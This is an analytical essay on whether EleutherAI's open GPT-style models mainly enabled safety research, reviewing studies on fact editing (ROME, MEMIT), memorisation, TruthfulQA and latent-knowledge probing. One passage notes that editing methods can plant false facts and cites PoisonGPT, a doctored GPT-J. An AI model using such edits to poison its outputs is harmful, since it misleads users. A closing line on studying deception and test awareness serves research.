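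The order among the open models changes quickly. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, though it was significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The Decoder reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 then overtook it in a joint test by the two institutes, but was still well behind the leading American models. By 16 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 led the open models on Epoch's cyber index and was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. All three models come from Chinese companies.

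Cottier's 23 months and Epoch's four measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that EleutherAI shortened the lead. Cottier measured how long it took for one open model to match GPT-3, and he thinks GPT-3 itself arrived about eleven months earlier than people expected from the trend. Epoch averaged over many models and counted an open model as having caught up when the evidence could not clearly separate it from the closed one. Its earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by its measure the gap has recently grown a little.

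Much of the change since 2020 also has causes that don't involve EleutherAI. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million and that OPT-175B's, two years later, cost $1.7 million, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. DeepMind's published results on smaller models reduced the cost further. Large companies in China and America then decided to spend heavily on models that they gave away. EleutherAI had released the last of its GPT-3 replications by February 2022, when no openly available model matched GPT-3. One can only guess how much later these companies would have started without EleutherAI, but Meta, which has the clearest record, probably wouldn't have started any later.

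## Did the models mainly serve safety researchers?

Defenders of the releases claim that the models made safety research possible and that this was their main effect. Testing the first claim means asking, for each study, whether the researchers needed a model's weights and whether GPT-2, an API or another group's model would have done as well. The second claim requires evidence about everyone who used the models. "Safety research" is used broadly here to include work on interpretability, leaks of private text and false statements.

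### Finding a fact inside a model

A GPT-style model will complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", so its weights must store that fact somehow. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place. Their method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the researchers save the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for every token at every layer.
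2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put one saved hidden state back, at one token and one layer. They let the model finish and record how much of the lost probability returns.

They repeat the third run for every combination of token and layer. GPT-2 XL, the version with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt has 480 places to try. The score for each place is its indirect effect:

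indirect effect = *P*(Seattle, restored run) − *P*(Seattle, corrupted run)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's average probability of the right answer from 27 percent to about 8.5 percent. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Most of this recovery seemed to come from the feed-forward steps. Restoring their outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention steps. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward steps in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject when processing reaches the end of the name.

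They tested this by changing facts, with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats a grid of weights *W* in one feed-forward step as a memory. Multiplying *W* by a list of numbers *k* that identifies a subject gives a list *v* that holds the subject's properties. To give the subject *k*\* new properties *v*\*, the researchers replace *W* with

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) *u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*\*), where *u* = *C*⁻¹*k*\*

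Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. The grid *C* summarises the lists produced when the model processes Wikipedia text, and it keeps the change small for other subjects. The edit has the same form as a LoRA fine-tune with *r* = 1, but a formula produces it without further training of the weights.

Meng and colleagues then inserted false statements, one at a time, into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The first two rows of the table give the percentage of cases where the model rated the false answer more likely than the true one. The third gives the percentage where it still preferred the truth about a similar subject that the edit should not have affected.

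| Test | GPT-2 XL before | GPT-2 XL after | GPT-J before | GPT-J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited statement | 22.2 | 100.0 | 16.3 | 99.9 |
| Same statement, reworded | 24.7 | 96.4 | 18.6 | 99.1 |
| Similar subjects | 78.1 | 75.4 | 83.0 | 78.9 |

None of this would have been possible through an ordinary API, which doesn't let customers overwrite hidden states or weights. But the group made the discovery on GPT-2 XL, whose weights OpenAI had published in 2019. As a check, they ran causal traces on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B and found much the same pattern, though attention played a larger part in the first layers. This showed that the result held in models up to 13 times as large.

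### Ten thousand edits, and their uses

EleutherAI's models were more central to the follow-up. ROME changes one fact at a time, and GPT-J's performance dropped noticeably after a few dozen edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads many edits over several layers (the fourth to the ninth in GPT-J). It computes the change that best fits the old and new facts together, instead of forcing one new fact to fit exactly.

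"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" tested MEMIT, a method for changing many facts stored in a model at once, only on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false statements, GPT-J rated the new answer as more likely than the original in 98.9 percent of cases and GPT-NeoX-20B in 97.2 percent. ROME, an earlier editing method, managed about 50 percent on GPT-J. MEMIT also did some damage, lowering GPT-J's score on similar subjects from 83.5 to 73.7. The 10,000 edits took about seven and a half hours. GPT-J fitted on one workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory, and GPT-NeoX-20B needed two. The two models were therefore convenient for university groups, which could study the inner workings of models larger than GPT-2 on affordable hardware.

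Later work was less encouraging. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested MEMIT on GPT-J by editing one fact at a time, using 2,000 examples. The model got steadily worse at recalling facts the edits were not meant to change. MEMIT still lost far fewer of its earlier edits than ROME did.

It is also debatable whether MEMIT is safety research. Both projects received an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and correcting or auditing what a model has stored could help make AI safer. But Meng and colleagues present MEMIT as a way to keep search engines up to date and let companies add knowledge about their own products, which would make models more useful whether or not they became safer.

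Both papers also warn that someone could use the method to plant false information in a model. PoisonGPT, a doctored copy of GPT-J that a security firm made as a demonstration, was edited this way. Editing research probably made such tampering easier, and the release of GPT-J provided a model to tamper with.

### Text that models memorise

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) provides the best case for EleutherAI's releases, though not mainly because of the weights. The researchers wanted to know how much of its training text a model can repeat word for word, which matters if the text contains private or copyrighted material. An earlier study of GPT-2 had identified just 600 memorised examples by hand from 40 gigabytes of training text.

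The researchers, most of them at Google, took passages from the Pile, gave a model the beginning of each and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They used GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J. Their main sample deliberately included many passages that occur repeatedly in the Pile. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of the sample that a model could complete by 19 percentage points. GPT-J completed 33 percent of the passages when given 50 tokens of the original text and 65 percent when given 450.

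A better model might just guess better, so they gave the same passages to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on other text. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. They estimated from a second, random sample that GPT-J had memorised at least 1 percent of the Pile, or about eight gigabytes.

All this required only the models' outputs, so an API would have been enough if its owner had also published the training text, which OpenAI had not done. Without the text, the researchers could not have known what to prompt with or whether a match was real. Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem with Meta's OPT models, whose training text only partly overlapped with the Pile. Even the 66-billion-parameter version repeated less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, but they could not tell whether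 careful cleaning or a slightly different mix of text was responsible.

Google's T5 was the main alternative, since its training text was public. The researchers tested it too, using a task that suited its design, filling in missing words. Of the passages that occurred 100 times, a three-billion-parameter T5 completed 3.5 percent correctly, and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed 53.6 percent. The tasks differ, so the exact ratio means little, but a study of T5 alone would have made memorisation look like a much smaller problem than it was for GPT-style models.

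Later researchers chose EleutherAI's models for the same reason. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) examines where in its weights a model stores a memorised paragraph. The researchers needed access to the weights, and they used the smallest GPT-Neo because its training text was public and a small model is easier to analyse.

### Truthfulness

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They compared GPT-3, the GPT-Neo models and GPT-J, GPT-2, and a version of T5. The best model, the full GPT-3 with a helpful prompt, avoided false statements on 58 percent of questions, while a person with internet access managed 94 percent. Within each family, the larger models generally did worse. GPT-J was 17 percent less truthful than a GPT-Neo that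 the researchers describe as 60 times smaller. (The sizes they give, 6 billion and 125 million, make it 48 times.)

This was striking because larger models do better on most tests, and it suggested that scaling alone would not make models honest. Part of the explanation is less worrying, since Lin and colleagues counted "no comment" and irrelevant remarks as truthful, and the smaller models gave less informative answers. But the larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where models could not give uninformative answers.

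Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, so their main result did not depend on access to any model's weights. EleutherAI's models helped rule out the objection that the result came from how the questions were chosen. The researchers had written 437 of the questions by trying them on the full GPT-3 and dropping those it reliably got right, which alone would make the largest GPT-3 look bad. They had not filtered questions this way against GPT-J, so its poor performance is better evidence of a general trend. GPT-2 provided some of the same evidence, over a smaller range of sizes.

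### What a model has learned but does not write

A language model can write a false sentence even when its internal activations contain enough information to identify the true one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) tests a method for extracting that information without being given any correct answers. This matters for safety because people may one day be unable to check what a very capable system writes.

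They took each yes-or-no question and wrote it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They fed both versions to a model and trained a small probe on its hidden states to give each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training made this quantity as small as possible:

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is small when one of the probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 score 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25.

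The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on ten sets of questions. Like the researchers' averages, it leaves out a sixth model, T0, because its makers had trained it on nine of the ten sets.

| Model | Model's own answers | Burns and colleagues' probe | Probe trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
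| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |

On average, the probe beat the models' own answers by 4.0 points. Without GPT-J, the average gain would have been 3.6, so the paper would have reached the same conclusion. Its most interesting result came from UnifiedQA, whose own accuracy fell by 9.5 points when the researchers put wrongly answered questions in the prompt, while the probe's accuracy did not fall. GPT-J did make the finding broader, because it was the only GPT-style model in the study. The probe requires access to hidden states, but all the other models had public weights too.

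Later researchers questioned whether the probe finds knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that many features of a text could satisfy the two conditions, and that the most prominent one may not be truth.

### The tuned lens and function vectors

Two studies from 2023 better support the view that GPT-2 was not enough. A model builds up its prediction layer by layer, and an older technique, the logit lens, reads the unfinished prediction at an earlier layer by applying the model's last step there. It works fairly well on GPT-2 but poorly on GPT-Neo, so researchers who had studied only GPT-2 might have believed that it worked in general. In one of the studies, EleutherAI, the safety organisation FAR AI and academics in Boston and Toronto developed the tuned lens, which gives more reliable readings by training a small translator for each layer. They tested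 it on models of up to 20 billion parameters.

Function vectors come from David Bau's group at Northeastern University, which also worked on ROME. If a prompt contains several pairs of opposites, such as "hot, cold", a capable model will give the opposite of the next word. The group found that a small number of attention components in GPT-J carry a compact signal for the task. When they averaged this signal over many prompts and added it to the model's hidden state as it processed a prompt with no examples, the model often performed the task.

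This experiment needs access to the weights of a model that learns well from examples, and GPT-2 is weak at that. The experiment fits the argument EleutherAI made in 2021 almost exactly. But Llama 2 was available by the time the work appeared, and the researchers used it alongside GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B.

### Was GPT-2 enough?

GPT-2 was enough for finding where a model stores facts, but not for measuring memorisation, because OpenAI had kept its training text private. It was probably too weak for studying function vectors, and it would have given a misleading picture of the logit lens. So Leahy's colleagues, who had told him to make do with GPT-2, were wrong in some cases, though he could hardly have named those cases in advance.

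He replied to them that he had learned most from building large models and studying them closely. That supports training GPT-J, but EleutherAI could have done so without publishing the weights. His stronger evidence is the work outsiders did with the models, such as the fact-editing work from Bau's group and the use of GPT-Neo by Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, both of which he has mentioned. Even the critics who thought EleutherAI had mostly failed at its safety aims accepted that its models had enabled some valuable research.

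The dates weaken the claim somewhat. GPT-J had no close open equivalent from June to December 2021, when Meta published its Fairseq models. Of the seven studies described here, only TruthfulQA came out in that period, and it relied mainly on OpenAI's API. ROME and the memorisation study followed in February 2022, so their researchers had probably started work before Meta's models were available. MEMIT and the others appeared between October 2022 and late 2023, when researchers could also have used Meta's models. Switching might have been slower and less convenient, but they could probably still have done the work.

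The memorisation study is the exception, since Meta didn't publish the training text of its models. Researchers could not easily have found another GPT-style model with its complete training text. EleutherAI announced the Pile before any of the three model releases, but the text was much more useful for studying memorisation once there were models trained on it.

### Who used the models?

The second claim, that safety research was the models' main effect, is much harder to support. Biderman gave the defenders' view in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement for Senator Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forum, a series of US Senate meetings on AI policy. She was EleutherAI's executive director and was asking for more public money for open research, so she had reason to present the group's work favourably.

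Biderman told the forum that "hundreds of researchers" had used the three families of models to study how and why language models behave as they do. Her linked examples include ROME and the memorisation study. She also argued that keeping models closed merely hides their dangers, and that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test a model's limits. If that is right, API access is a less dependable substitute for weights than it looks, even for studies that need only outputs.

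Safety was only part of her case. She said that the founders had objected to OpenAI's secrecy because it "stifled innovation", especially research on the capabilities, limitations and biases of such models. Much of the statement is about American leadership in AI and tools for mathematicians. She also said that each of the three releases had been the largest open-source language model in the world. Phang and colleagues claim only that they were the largest public English models of the GPT type, and exclude Megatron-11B because it performed so badly. Their claim is more accurate, since T5 was larger than GPT-J.

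EleutherAI now says that it spent its early years providing access to large models when almost none were public, and that it turned to the questions such models raise only later, as access improved. This account fits the record, and it implies that wider access was the main purpose of the GPT-3 replications, with safety research as one of the hoped-for uses. According to Phang and colleagues, the group's own interpretability work was still unpublished in October 2022, eight months after the last of the three releases. Until then, most of the published safety research with the models came from outsiders.

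The available totals don't show what share of users were safety researchers. EleutherAI doesn't break down its download total or its count of more than 200 research papers by purpose. The papers, which include work on mathematics and protein structure, are the group's own, so their number doesn't show how many outsiders used GPT-J. Biderman's "hundreds of researchers" covers people studying any aspect of the models' behaviour.

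Users of NovelAI and Chai far outnumbered safety researchers, and most of the derivatives described earlier had declared uses such as fiction, role-play, conversation or business tasks. The number of users is a poor measure of importance, though, because a good paper can affect many later systems, while an adventure story usually affects only its user.

The balance is less clear among researchers. If Hobbhahn and Räuker's ratio of at least 65 other papers to each safety paper also holds for researchers, safety researchers would have had to be at least 65 times as likely as others to use the models to make up half of the academic users. They probably were more likely to use them, since many needed access to a model's internals, but a 65-fold difference would be large.

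### How one could count

A rough count of how the models were used would not be very expensive. Someone could collect every paper that cites GPT-Neo, GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B and draw somewhat more than 400 at random, to leave 400 after discarding those that mention a model without running it. Two people would read each paper separately and record the purpose of the study, whether it needed weights, and which other models the researchers could have used at the time. With 400 usable papers, the result would be accurate to within about five percentage points.

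The hardest decision would be what to count as safety research. ROME, MEMIT and the memorisation study could each be included or excluded. It would be best to publish two totals, a narrow one for work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm and a broad one that also includes privacy, bias and interpretability. A large gap between them would be informative, because people who disagree about EleutherAI may also disagree about the definition.

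Papers leave out most hobbyists and companies, so the count would need a second sample, drawn from the fine-tuned versions posted on Hugging Face. Many of their pages state an intended use, which readers could classify in the same way. Products such as Griffin would still be missing unless the researchers added them by hand. Neither sample would measure what would have happened without EleutherAI's models. The record of available substitutes would be more useful for estimating that than the totals.

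### Pythia and the models that researchers use now

EleutherAI eventually built a set of models specifically for research, the 2023 Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained them all on the same text in the same order, and published that order along with snapshots of each model. Researchers can therefore check what text a model had been trained on before it acquired an ability, or compare two sizes without differences in training text affecting the result.

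The GPT-3 replications were less suitable for this. GPT-Neo and GPT-J have different designs, so comparing them mixes the effects of size and design. Carlini and colleagues could not easily add GPT-NeoX-20B to their study because it used a different tokenizer and training set-up. Pythia solved both problems with models smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B. This suggests that consistency and full records matter more than being near the frontier for much safety research.

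Researchers took up the new models quickly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) reports experiments mostly on Pythia, with one on the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME, a model-editing method first tested on other models, to Pythia and to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

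GPT-J stayed in use longest in fact-editing research, where it became a standard test subject. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses GPT-J alongside LLaMA and keeps the settings from the original MEMIT experiments. Reusing an old model makes new results comparable with earlier ones, which is a reason to keep using it even when better models are available.

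Most safety research now needs newer models. Researchers who study the internals of models often use Google's Gemma 2, because Google published a large set of interpretability tools for it in 2024. Researchers commonly use Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. For work on removing dangerous knowledge, EleutherAI and its partners trained new models in 2025 instead of reusing GPT-J, because they had to control the training data from the start.

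EleutherAI says it now studies behaviours including deception, flattery of the user and awareness of being tested. GPT-J is poorly suited to that work because EleutherAI never trained it to act as an assistant.
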